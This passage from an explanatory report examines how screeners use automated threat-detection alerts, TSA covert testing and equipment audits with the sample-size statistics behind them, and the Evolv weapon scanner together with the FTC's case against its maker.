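The average loss of 8 points includes knives in bags without a mark. In the group that saw only misplaced marks, the software marked the wrong object in half the bags with knives. If screeners found the other knives as usual, the loss for knives with a misplaced mark was about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knives had a misplaced mark, but screeners did no better, which would imply a loss of about 32 points for those knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced marks learned to treat a wrong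 alarm as a hint to look for something else. Screeners in the mixed group could not use that rule, and neither could screeners at an airport, where most wrong alarms are on harmless bags.

The effect on an airport's overall hit rate would be smaller. If the software raises a false explosives alarm on 7% of bags, about 70 of every 1,000 bags with a knife would have a misplaced mark. If the hit rate on those 70 bags fell by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners would miss about 11 to 22 more knives. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they would miss 32 to 64 more.

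It is unclear why screeners miss these knives. They may look mainly at the rectangle, or they may stop searching once they have decided that the marked object is harmless. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that misplaced marks made screeners answer sooner. Screeners recognised many of the misplaced marks as wrong, so an operator can correctly dismiss an alarm and still miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

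Huegli and colleagues cite an older experiment in which students viewing greyscale images missed most knives when the software marked something else. Colour makes weapons easier to notice, which may have limited the effect on the professional screeners.

### Sending every marked bag for a search

One remedy is to automate the decision about alarms instead of leaving it to the screener. Every bag that the EDSCB marks then goes to a second officer, who searches it by hand or tests it for traces of explosive. The screener still checks the images for weapons and for bombs that the software has missed.

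Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared this arrangement with on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener decides whether an alarm is correct. The automated decision led to better detection than either on-screen resolution or screening without software. It also raised the false alarm rate slightly, to a level the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

Better detection is partly built into the arrangement, since the screener can no longer cancel a correct alarm. In the formula above, c becomes 1. Applying this to the 2022 experiment with electronic devices gives the following estimates:

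| | Bombs sent for a search | Harmless images sent for a search |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener decides | 54% | 9% |
| Trays, automatic referral | 85% | 18% |
| Bags, screener decides | 39% | 4% |
| Bags, automatic referral | 80% | 13% |

Automatic referral would double the detection of bombs in bags and roughly triple the number of unnecessary searches. These estimates assume that screeners would examine unmarked images as carefully as before, but they might be less careful if they came to rely on the software to find explosives. Even when a bag containing a bomb is sent for a search, the second officer might not find it.

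Whether an airport can manage the searches depends mainly on the software's false alarm rate. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could test all alarms for traces of explosive without slowing down if the rate was about 5%. CASRA considers automatic referral impractical at 20%, which is why some countries use on-screen resolution. CT scanners raise fewer false alarms than older multi-view machines. In 2021, airports and manufacturers, which have an interest in the technology, forecast that the scanners' rates would fall below 5%.

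Clear instructions to refer every marked bag should have the same effect, if screeners follow them. The experiments described here support this remedy only indirectly. Screeners dismissed correct alarms when they were free to decide, but none of the experiments compared screeners who had such instructions with screeners who did not. A screener who is sure that the marked item is a jar of jam may let the bag pass despite the instructions when the queue is long, which automatic referral would prevent.

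Referral also helps when the system marks the wrong object, but only if the officer searches the whole bag. A trace test may show that the marked object is not an explosive but miss a knife next to it.

With image on alarm only, a screener may still clear an APIDS alarm on the screen. The experiments with explosives suggest that screeners could clear correct alarms this way, especially for weapons that are hard to recognise. But a pistol is easier to identify than a block of explosive, so this may happen much less often with guns.

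Airports could instead have screeners continue to resolve alarms on screen, but with better images. In an experiment described in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), 51 screeners of checked baggage judged 256 bags as they would after an automated alarm. One group saw each bag from two fixed angles, and the other could rotate a 3D image and view it in slices. The 3D group was better at detecting bombs, with no significant difference in false alarms, although none of the screeners had used 3D images at work before. The 3D group took longer mainly on harmless, cluttered bags. Half the bags contained a bomb, so the experiment does not show whether 3D images would prevent screeners from dismissing alarms that are almost always false.

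### Alarms that show how confident the software is

A likelihood alarm shows whether the software is nearly certain or barely above its threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this format at Tsinghua University with simulated subway baggage. The analysis covers 18 graduate students, who searched for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. The software was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each student judged 100 images with each alarm format, and 30% of the images held a target.

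The ordinary, binary alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. With the most reliable software, the messages had these meanings:

| Message | Images with a target | Images without a target | Share with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

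The likelihood alarm's additional messages show the operator where a second look is most worthwhile. An operator who ignored the distinctions between messages would still have as much information as with the binary alarm, so in theory the likelihood alarm should do no harm.

At 90% reliability, however, students did worse with it. Their average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone and about 2.8 for students with the binary alarm. Zhou suggests that the uncertain messages caused confusion and stress without adding much, because the software was usually right.

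With the binary alarm, the students improved on the software's d′ by about 70% when the software was least reliable, but by only 11% when it was most reliable. Zhou attributes this to the students' own d′, estimated at about 2, which was below that of the best software. A person can still improve on better software by noticing different items, but the possible improvement is smaller.

Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable software and binary alarms or automated decisions for more reliable software. The results support only part of this recommendation. At 70% and 80% reliability, performance did not differ significantly between the two alarm formats, and the finding at 90% is based on six students. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the software, even though one of the research questions was whether people perform worse than the software. Two more of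 the 21 recruits are missing from the analysis without explanation.

The automated decision in this experiment worked like "image on alarm only", hiding every image the software judged safe. Zhou compared it with the other formats only on trust. Students with the least reliable software disliked it, while those with the most reliable software rated it highest, but only one of the differences was statistically significant. Even the most reliable software would have hidden three of every 30 targets, and a high trust rating doesn't make that acceptable.

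Likelihood alarms would pose a further problem in airports. If only one bag in 10,000 held a target, the "Danger" message from Zhou's best software would be correct about one time in 540. The messages would still help to rank the bags, but operators could easily learn to ignore the most serious one.

### Looking before the mark appears

If screeners saw the automated system's rectangle only after making a first judgement, a misplaced one would not direct their initial search. The same could be done for SNCF's camera operators.

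None of the experiments described here tests this arrangement. Chavaillaz and colleagues came closest by letting participants switch the mark on or off while viewing an image, or choose a frame around the whole bag that warned of a weapon without locating it. Participants could therefore search first and ask for help afterwards, but on average they changed the setting only about once every four images. Three of the 15 screeners who had the software kept its support switched off throughout. The results do not distinguish images that participants searched before seeing the mark from those in which the mark was there from the start, so they can't show whether the order matters.

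The method's drawbacks are that a second look takes time and that a screener who has just declared a bag safe may be reluctant to change the answer. If screeners respond to the mark only by defending their first judgement, it will do little to help them find bare explosives, which they often fail to recognise even when the software marks them. A useful experiment would show two groups the same images, one with immediate marks and the other with delayed ones, and compare how many knives beside a misplaced mark and how many correctly marked explosives each group found.

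Automatic referral has the strongest evidence of these remedies. Clear instructions can help only if screeners follow them. Likelihood alarms have so far produced one poor result and have not been shown to help.

### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

All these experiments used simulated tasks in which targets were far more common than in real traffic. Targets appeared in 12.5% of images in the experiment with electronic devices, 24% in the one with misplaced marks, 30% in the subway simulation, and 50% in the tests of students and of 3D imaging. Because of the prevalence effect, screeners are likely to miss a larger share of targets at an airport. For this reason, Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced marks to do more harm in real working conditions.

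Other differences could have the opposite effect. A missed bomb in an experiment harms nobody, so screeners might be more careful about dismissing an alarm at an airport, where lives depend on it. Airport procedures and supervisors may also limit when they can dismiss one.

The sessions were also short. In the two experiments by Huegli and colleagues, participants practised on 56 and 66 images and finished in 60 and 90 minutes, respectively. They saw at most 80 alarms in the main test. The screeners in Buser's airport study checked about 370 bags an hour. At that pace, software with a false alarm rate of 7% would produce about 26 false alarms an hour. A screener would see thousands over months, and a laboratory session can't reproduce the habits that so many false alarms may create.

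Each of the two experiments also took place at a single airport and simulated multi-view X-ray machines, which many airports are replacing with CT scanners. The researchers share colleagues, methods and often CASRA's training simulator, so their matching results are weaker confirmation than matching results from independent groups would be.

There is even less evidence on how experienced screeners work with APIDS. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on software that marks knives and guns. The experiment tested how much a correct mark improves detection, whether screeners do worse when the software misses a weapon, and whether they concentrate less when they have the software. CASRA promised to share the results after the analysis, but none appear to be public yet. Eye tracking could show whether a screener never looked at an unmarked knife or looked at it and failed to recognise it.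 Screeners who don't look need a different search procedure, while better images or training would be more useful for those who look but don't recognise the knife.

Airports could collect some of the missing evidence during normal work. Threat image projection could draw a rectangle around some of its artificial bombs and weapons, leave others unmarked and place a few rectangles on harmless objects nearby. Airports could then measure compliance, reliance and the effect of misplaced marks. These tests would appear among the thousands of false alarms that screeners see at work but laboratory participants do not.

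## Covert tests and equipment checks at US airports

In a covert test, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to get a mock bomb or a weapon through airport security. The screeners on duty aren't told, and the test item arrives among ordinary passengers and bags. Covert tests therefore avoid the main weakness of the laboratory experiments, in which targets were far more common than at a real airport. They also test the scanners, searches and procedures together.

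The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an internal watchdog independent of the TSA, runs some of the covert tests. *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (Roth, 2016) reports that his office carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and early 2016. The TSA also tests itself, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those tests in *Aviation Security* (April 2019).

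### How a covert test works

GAO describes the usual procedure:

1. Planners write a scenario that specifies the item and the route it will take: on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked baggage.
2. They notify the TSA's security director at the airport and the local police that testing is about to begin.
3. The tester goes through the same steps as any passenger. At a checkpoint these are a document check, a metal detector or body scanner, an X-ray of the bags and, after an alarm, a pat-down, a search or a test for traces of explosive.
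4. The airport passes if staff recognise the item and keep it out of the departure area.
5. The testers discuss the result with the screeners and their supervisors. By law, a screener who fails may not do that task again before completing extra training.

A checkpoint can miss an item at any of several steps. Suppose a scanner raises an alarm for 90% of test items, a screener confirms 80% of these alarms, and the officer who searches the bag finds the item in 90% of the resulting searches. The checkpoint as a whole then stops about 65% of test items (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), while a laboratory test of the scanner would measure only its 90% alarm rate.

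Testers have to record what happens during a test, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show which step went wrong. The TSA's Inspection office, which tests equipment and procedures as well as people, notes details such as the brand of X-ray machine and whether the screener stopped the belt to examine the tester's bag.

### The results from 2015 and 2017

The best-known result is that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, a news report by Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), attributed the figure to officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. The figure has not been officially published because the detailed results are classified, but it is credible. John Roth, the inspector general at the time, called the results troubling, and he told Congress that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar ones, according to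 Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

The failure rate across the 70 tests was 96%. If the tests were independent, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of about 88% to 99% for tests of that kind, so bad luck can't explain the high rate.

The TSA and the inspector general disagreed about what the tests represented. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA: Terrible At Security But Finally Willing To Work On Its Problems*, the TSA argued that the tests covered only one part of its capabilities and that the overall system remained effective. Roth (2015), the inspector general, replied in *TSA: Security Gaps* that his office had tested checkpoint operations as a whole under real conditions and had found failures of technology, procedure and people. He also rejected the suggestion that the tests misrepresented aviation security overall.

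Roth is persuasive about the checkpoint. He undercut the Department of Homeland Security's explanation for the failures by pointing out that the testers were ordinary auditors, not specialists (The Washington Times, 2015). But his wider claim goes too far, because intelligence work might stop a real plot before anyone reaches the airport, and a test that begins at the checkpoint can't measure that.

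The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG (2017), reports weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no failure rate. When ABC News asked an unnamed source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark", according to TheBlaze (2017). The TSA accepted the findings and promised to carry out the recommendations, International Airport Review reported.

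The drop from 96% to 80% may not reflect an improvement, because the second figure is an anonymous source's approximate answer and the two rounds of tests may have used different items and different routes through security. Only a repeat of the same tests could show whether screening had improved.

### Why the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic

A failure rate of 96% means that staff missed 96% of the items that testers carried. It doesn't mean that staff wrongly cleared 96% of all passengers, since nearly all passengers carry nothing dangerous. The failure rate for weapons in ordinary traffic may also differ, because the test items may be harder to find than the weapons passengers usually bring.

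Suppose screeners find 90% of the pistols that passengers have forgotten in their bags and 30% of the mock bombs that testers carry. A covert test that uses only mock bombs then has a failure rate of 70%. If nine in ten dangerous items in ordinary traffic are forgotten pistols and the rest are as hard to find as the mock bombs, screeners miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70%, or 16%, of the dangerous items in ordinary traffic. Both figures are correct, but the 70% is more relevant to defence against a prepared attacker.

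The results also depend on which scenarios are tested. The Inspection office bases its scenarios on current intelligence and, according to GAO, generally doesn't spend its limited resources on weaknesses that the TSA already knows well. A second TSA office, Security Operations, relied mainly on its managers' judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. In 2017 it planned 30 scenarios, only one of which involved the lanes for passengers whom the TSA has checked in advance, although the TSA's risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios for those lanes. An average over scenarios chosen in this way doesn't represent typical passengers or likely attackers.

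Covert tests with threat items also measure only misses, so they can't show whether body scanners send some people for extra screening more often than others. GAO told Congress in 2023 that this can happen, for example to people who wear religious headwear. To measure false alarms, an auditor needs records of how many harmless passengers and bags staff stopped.

The detection rates and specific weaknesses found in the TSA's tests are classified, and its screening procedures are restricted. The public therefore cannot check whether billions of dollars of equipment and repeated rounds of training have improved detection.

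### Tests that screeners recognise

A covert test works only if the screeners don't know it is happening. Security Operations used two groups of testers. TSA staff at each airport ran local tests with recruited testers, and headquarters sent teams with no connection to the airport to run some of the same scenarios and check the local results. Comparing the two sets of results can show what happens when screeners know about a test.

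GAO compared detection rates from about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 in the first half of fiscal year 2018. In all three six-month periods, headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local teams, by more than the TSA considered acceptable. For checked baggage, the difference was within that limit. A contractor had found the same problem in 2015, when screeners did worse on its tests than on identical ones run by local staff.

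GAO's auditors watched 22 covert tests, some run locally and others by headquarters. Screeners passed every local test but failed many of the headquarters tests. The auditors found some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

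Some of the difference may have come from the test items, which about 80 local teams each assembled from instructions. TSA officials acknowledged that this made some items easier to detect than others. Even so, the TSA had been reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance. In 2018 it told the office that it was reviewing the quality of these results and expected to develop new measures.

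The Inspection office tests more carefully. It picks airports at random within size categories, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, before word spreads. It decides in advance which results to exclude, for example when a screener has seen the same item in an earlier test, so that nobody can discard inconvenient failures afterwards. Its classified reports must also give a margin of error for each detection rate.

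Testers also had trouble explaining failures. Security Operations asked them to choose one of three causes: the screener didn't know the procedure, performed it badly or didn't consider it important. Testers told GAO that they chose one by default after ruling out the other two. All three concern the screener, so a failure that began with a poor X-ray image could be recorded as human error. The TSA might then order more training when the machine needed repair.

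### From a finding to a correction

Test results can lead to better screening. In 2016, Security Operations analysed results from several testing programmes and found that screeners struggled to judge certain kinds of objects on X-rays. The TSA tried procedures that gave screeners a clearer image, found that detection improved, and introduced them nationwide.

The TSA was slow to act on other findings. In 2015 it set up a process for correcting security weaknesses, and the Inspection office submitted nine, three of which concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018, the TSA had closed one, two years after it was submitted, because another office had changed its policy. The TSA had taken between four and seven months to put anyone in charge of three others. GAO found that the process had no deadlines. GAO made nine recommendations about covert testing, and the TSA agreed with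 all of them.

DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), based on covert tests, again reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment. It gives no failure rate and makes three recommendations.

The inspector general's latest known covert tests of checkpoints led to an open conflict. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent the Secretary of Homeland Security an urgent letter about a serious finding on 26 August 2025, according to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases. The finding concerned whether equipment could still detect threats after a recent change in screening policy. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported from internal correspondence that in September the department allowed only 13 people to see a key finding, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

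Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November, and the department had 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. The auditors could not discuss the problem they had found with the agency responsible for correcting it. The Secretary, Kristi Noem, testified that all the recommendations were already in place, but Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this, and the recommendations remained "open and unresolved". The policy was still in force in April, after Noem's dismissal.

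### Scanners after installation

Covert tests make up only a tiny share of security screenings, while the scanners run every day. The TSA therefore needs a separate way to check whether scanners still detect what they did when they were new.

The TSA's detection standards specify which items a machine must detect, the minimum hit rate and the maximum false alarm rate. In the cases covered by GAO's second 2019 report titled *Aviation Security*, a new standard took two to seven years to put into effect because manufacturers had to develop new software or hardware and the TSA had to test and install it.

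Before installation, the TSA certifies that a machine meets the standard. Screeners then calibrate it regularly, which confirms that it is at least minimally operational. GAO found that neither step establishes whether the machine still meets the standard years later. According to Nextgov's *TSA Isn't Doing Enough To Ensure Screening Tech Continues Working Over Time* (2019), certification confirms performance only at one point in time, and parts can wear out afterwards.

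In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of installed machines that detect traces of explosives or check bottled liquids, and found that some no longer met the requirements. The tests didn't cover the larger scanners used for bags and bodies, so they don't show how well those had held up.

TSA officials replied that no rule required them to make sure installed machines still met detection requirements. GAO pointed to federal internal control standards, which require agencies to monitor performance over time, according to FEDagent's *GAO Report Targets TSA's Ability to Keep Up with Tech Changes*. The department then agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations. HSToday notes that testing with live explosives in an airport would be expensive and extremely difficult, and that staff can't regularly move large scanners to a laboratory.

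GAO gives this status for the recommendations, with updates from February 2026:

| Recommendation to the TSA | Status |
|---|---|
| Update the guidance for developing detection standards | Closed, implemented |
| Document key decisions about those standards | Closed, implemented |
| Document how risk affects where machines go | Open |
| Develop a process to check detection after installation | Closed, implemented |
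| Carry out that process | Open, partially addressed |

TSA policy is now to review each technology every two to three years. Because the agency can't use explosives or harmless substitutes in these reviews, it measures the parts that detection depends on. For checked-baggage scanners, it uses a national standard for CT image quality. GAO called this notable progress but doubted whether the TSA was collecting enough data, and it wanted specific test plans for body and CT scanners. In February 2026, the TSA said it had tested the image quality of body scanners and had a plan to measure the decline of installed CT scanners. GAO had not yet assessed the results.

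Image quality is useful but indirect evidence of how well a scanner detects threats. If the images are as good as they were at certification, and the same software analyses them at the same threshold, the scanner should detect about as much as before. Poor images are a clear warning, but the software may not be working properly even when the images are good, since someone may have changed the threshold or installed a faulty update.

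### How many tests an audit needs

An auditor may want to show that a system hardly ever fails. If a system misses a share p of all targets, the chance that it completes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the miss rate at which a clean run would be so unlikely, 5%, that they can reject that rate and all higher ones:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

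| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure to support a miss rate below 1%. With one failure, the total rises to about 470 tests, and with two, to about 630. If the fault is repaired, the auditor should exclude the failure only if the count restarts from zero with the repaired system.

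The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many bags an airport screens. The TSA reported about 5.1 million carry-on bags a day nationwide in 2019, and 300 tests support the same claim about all that traffic as they would about a small airport's, provided the auditor draws them at random from the places and times the claim covers. A claim about one type of weapon needs enough tests of that type. If 100 of the 300 tests used guns, 100 used knives and 100 used mock bombs, the upper limit is 3% for each type and 1% for the mixture.

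The tests must also be independent, and tests at one airport often aren't, because they share equipment, supervisors and training. A common correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of tests at each airport and r is the correlation between their results. With ten tests at each of 30 airports and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 tests are then worth about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. This problem also affects the result from 2015. Fishel and colleagues mention dozens of airports, whereas 50skyshades' *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for "layers of security simply missing"*, a weaker source, mentions eight. If eight is right, the 70 tests averaged about nine per airport, and the range of 88% to 99% is too narrow.

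For one scenario in 2016, the Inspection office ran 280 tests at larger airports, which is enough to measure a high failure rate. If half the tests failed, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 12 for 70 tests. If none failed, the results would support only the conclusion that the miss rate was below about 1.1%.

### When software changes between tests

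A new version of detection software may behave differently from the old one, so old test results don't automatically apply to it. Suppose a checkpoint completes 200 tests without a miss, receives an update, and then completes 100 more without a miss. Only the last 100 tests were run on the version now in use, and they support a miss rate below 3%. All 300 would support a rate below 1% if the software had not changed. If testers manage 280 tests a year and a new version arrives every six months, each version gets about 140 tests, which is too few to support a miss rate below about 2%.

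An auditor can pool results from before and after the update if there is good evidence that it left detection unchanged. Running both versions on the same stored scans, as ECAC's test centres do, provides such evidence without anyone carrying a weapon through an airport. The comparison should cover individual scans as well as the total. If both versions find 900 of 1,000 threats, the new one may still have missed 40 knives that the old one found and detected 40 mock bombs that the old one missed.

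An auditor needs about 200 covert tests before an update and another 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that a checkpoint's hit rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. For the same chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 85%, the auditor needs almost 700 before and 700 after. A few covert tests after an update can catch a breakdown but will usually miss a moderate decline.

Stored scans can't fully replace covert tests because they don't test the screeners. In the Swiss experiments, screeners confirmed a smaller share of alarms when more of the alarms were false. An update that detects more explosives but also raises more false alarms could therefore do well on stored scans while the checkpoint finds fewer explosives. After an update that changes the false alarm rate, an airport should give screeners a few weeks to adjust and then test them again.

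All of this requires the airport to know which software version was running during each test. An inspector general's audit from September 2026 gives some reason for concern, although it dealt with the privacy of passengers' data on machines that check identity documents and faces. The vendor could extract passengers' document images without the TSA's knowledge while fixing or upgrading the machines, and the TSA had no clear policy for this access, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*. If a vendor had similar unrecorded access to a baggage scanner, an auditor could not be sure that the software tested in the spring was still in use in the autumn. With a log of every change to the software and its thresholds, kept by the TSA rather than the vendor, auditors could tell which version was in use and when to restart the count of tests.

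## Evolv weapon scanners in schools and the New York subway

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that checks people for guns, knives and bombs at the entrance to a building. Its maker, the Massachusetts company Evolv, sells it as a faster alternative to metal detectors because visitors can keep walking and leave most belongings in their pockets and bags. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving customers about what the scanner could do. Schools make up half of the company's business, and the FTC counted more than 800 schools that used the scanner.

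### How the scanner tells a gun from a laptop

The scanner sends out extremely low-frequency radio waves, similar to those in the anti-theft gates of shops. The waves magnetise metal objects or create electric currents in them, and the scanner measures the result. Evolv (2024) describes an object's response with a magnetic polarizability tensor, which is a table of nine numbers. In simplified form,

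m = M × H,

where H is the strength and direction of the field at the object, m is the object's magnetic response and M is the table. A single number would not be enough, because a knife that lies along the field responds differently from one that lies across it.

The software uses this table to calculate features related to the object's volume, shape and conductivity, and to how easily it magnetises. A classifier trained on weapons and on harmless things such as keys, phones and laptops then determines whether the system raises an alarm. According to Evolv (2025), the operator sees a camera picture of the visitor with the suspicious area marked and searches that area.

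The scanner does not take a picture of the object. A laptop or an umbrella in a full bag can resemble a weapon in the features it measures, and Evolv concedes that a system adjusted to ignore laptops may also miss some weapons.

The FTC is right in its complaint that Express can't detect a weapon without metal in it. But it goes a little too far in calling the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", a phrase Dori quotes, on the grounds that only metal sets Express off and harmless metal can do so too. In the New York subway, Express let a good deal of metal through without an alarm. It raised a false alarm for about 4% of the people it scanned, though nearly all of them presumably carried keys or a phone.

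### Seven sensitivity levels

Customers choose a sensitivity from A to G. A higher level lowers the threshold for an alarm, so the scanner should find more weapons and stop more harmless people. Evolv published these alert rates for one school:

| Level | Bags go through Express | Bags go through a separate X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
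| G | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

Real weapons are so rare that these alarm rates are nearly the same as false alarm rates. Evolv estimates that the level one step above D produces five times as many alarms. Even the 5% rate at level D depended on students passing their laptops around the scanner instead of carrying them through.

The two columns don't isolate the effect of removing the bags. The school also changed to a newer model of Express between the two measurements, and the second column leaves out the X-ray machine's alarms, for which Evolv gives no figures. The X-ray machine, eXpedite, stops its belt only when its software finds a possible threat, so operators can't catch what the software misses. The same is true of "image on alarm only" screening at airports.

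The table also lacks a hit rate for each level. A school can work out how many more students it would have to search at level F than at level D, but not how many more knives it would find.

### The stabbing in Utica and the FTC's complaint

In October 2022 an Evolv Express scanner at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, citing the FTC's court filing, reports that the rate had doubled, so the scanner was already falsely flagging about one student in four at the setting that missed the knife. According to the filing, Express also missed an off-duty police officer's gun and flagged a student's lunchbox.

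These incidents support the complaint's wider allegation, summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings and that its false alarm rate rose as high as 50% at higher settings. Evolv had advertised that customers could have both security and speed.

In its press summary, the FTC says Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 both to reduce false alarms and to detect more knives, but greater sensitivity increases false alarms. According to the FTC's filing, as quoted by NBC Chicago, Evolv responded to missed weapons and alarms on harmless items by suggesting new options to schools, including a higher sensitivity setting and conveyor belts. The setting was probably meant to catch more weapons, and the belts to keep laptops from setting off the alarm. This fits Evolv's warning to customers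 that the new setting would cause more false alarms, might require more staff and would still miss some knives.

Utica put its $3.7 million of equipment into storage and bought ordinary metal detectors. The superintendent told the BBC that Express "truly does not find knives". The injured student's lawsuit also blames the operators. According to Louisville Public Media (2023), his lawyers claim that school employees didn't understand the system or follow Evolv's training materials, and that the city police who ran it didn't understand its limitations. Both explanations could be true, because an operator who doesn't understand the settings may choose or keep one that misses knives. The scanner's alarm log and setting from that morning would show whether Express failed to sound an alarm or a person let one pass.

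### A settlement without an admission

The FTC filed its complaint and an agreed order on 26 November 2024, and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December. Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. No court has ruled on them, and the company paid no fine.

The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) permanently bars Evolv from making misleading claims about matters such as weapon detection, false alarms, screening speed and labour costs. Evolv may make a claim about these only if it already has competent and reliable evidence that the claim is true. It can still advertise a hit rate if it has sound tests to support it, and the order doesn't require it to publish those tests or reach any particular hit rate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked what the company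 had left to sell and described the order as a ban on any such claims, which overstates it.

The second part let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. It covered schools and districts that had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, except those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after their first deployment. Evolv said the eligible customers accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue. They got no refund of past payments. Ferguson explains that the section of the law the FTC had used allows only orders about future conduct, and another commissioner thought that even the right to cancel went beyond what the section allows.

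The order is final, and both sides gave up the right to appeal, although the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending in September 2026. Evolv had to submit a sworn compliance report after one year, and it must create records of its advertising and customer complaints for ten years.

Evolv says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The legal charge did concern marketing, but the FTC's allegation that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings is about effectiveness in the ordinary sense.

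### The test that Evolv called independent

The complaint's second charge concerns a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4). Evolv had presented the test as the work of a fully independent third party. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

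The public result was a score of 2.84 out of 3, but the full findings were less favorable. According to the test report, as quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, Express could not detect every knife at the setting used. The group also notes that Express detected certain pistols only 92% of the time. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If it came from 23 detections in 25 attempts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

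IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, obtained an earlier draft in which an evaluator observed that Express could not detect metals other than iron and steel, such as aluminium. Evolv had this comment removed. Aluminium conducts electricity, so the scanner's waves should produce currents in it. The failure may therefore have come from the classifier or the setting rather than the sensors, in which case a software update could have changed it since.

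Outsiders can't easily check the scanner's accuracy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, IPVM says it usually buys the equipment it tests, but Express is available only from Evolv, which never let IPVM test it. No independent measurement of the scanner's hit rate from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the best-known test is still one that Evolv helped to shape.

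### The subway trial

New York's police tried Express at 20 subway stations in 2024. The EFF reports 2,749 scans, with 118 false alarms, 12 knives found and no guns. The trial was small enough that one scanner could have done all the scans in about 46 minutes at Evolv's claimed capacity of 3,600 people an hour.

The scanners gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.3%. Knives made up 12 of the 130 reported finds and false alarms, or 9%. This is the positive predictive value if every knife was found through an alarm and the two figures include all the alarms. With so few knives, the long-run share could be from about 5% to 15%. It would be lower if only illegal weapons counted, since some knives are legal to carry.

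None of this shows how many weapons Express missed. The hit rate is

12 / (12 + weapons missed),

and the missed weapons, if there were any, were among the roughly 2,600 people who caused no alarm and whom the police therefore had no reason to search. If none of those people had a weapon, the hit rate was 100%. If 12 of them did, it was 50%, and if 108 did, it was 10%. The published figures would be the same in all three cases.

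The lack of gun detections is just as hard to interpret. If one rider in 2,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have about a one in four chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. Riders with guns could also have used another entrance.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers in court, called the trial "objectively a failure" because of the false alarms, according to StateScoop's *AI weapon-detection firm ‘deceptively’ advertised to schools, venues, says FTC*. The 4.3% false alarm rate is low compared with rates in schools that use Express, but in a busy station with 1,000 scans an hour it would produce 43 false alarms an hour, each sending police officers to a person they have reason to think is armed. The EFF warns that an unarmed person could be hurt or killed in such an encounter. Evolv's chief executive at the time had said that the subway was not a good place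 for the product.

### The case made by satisfied schools

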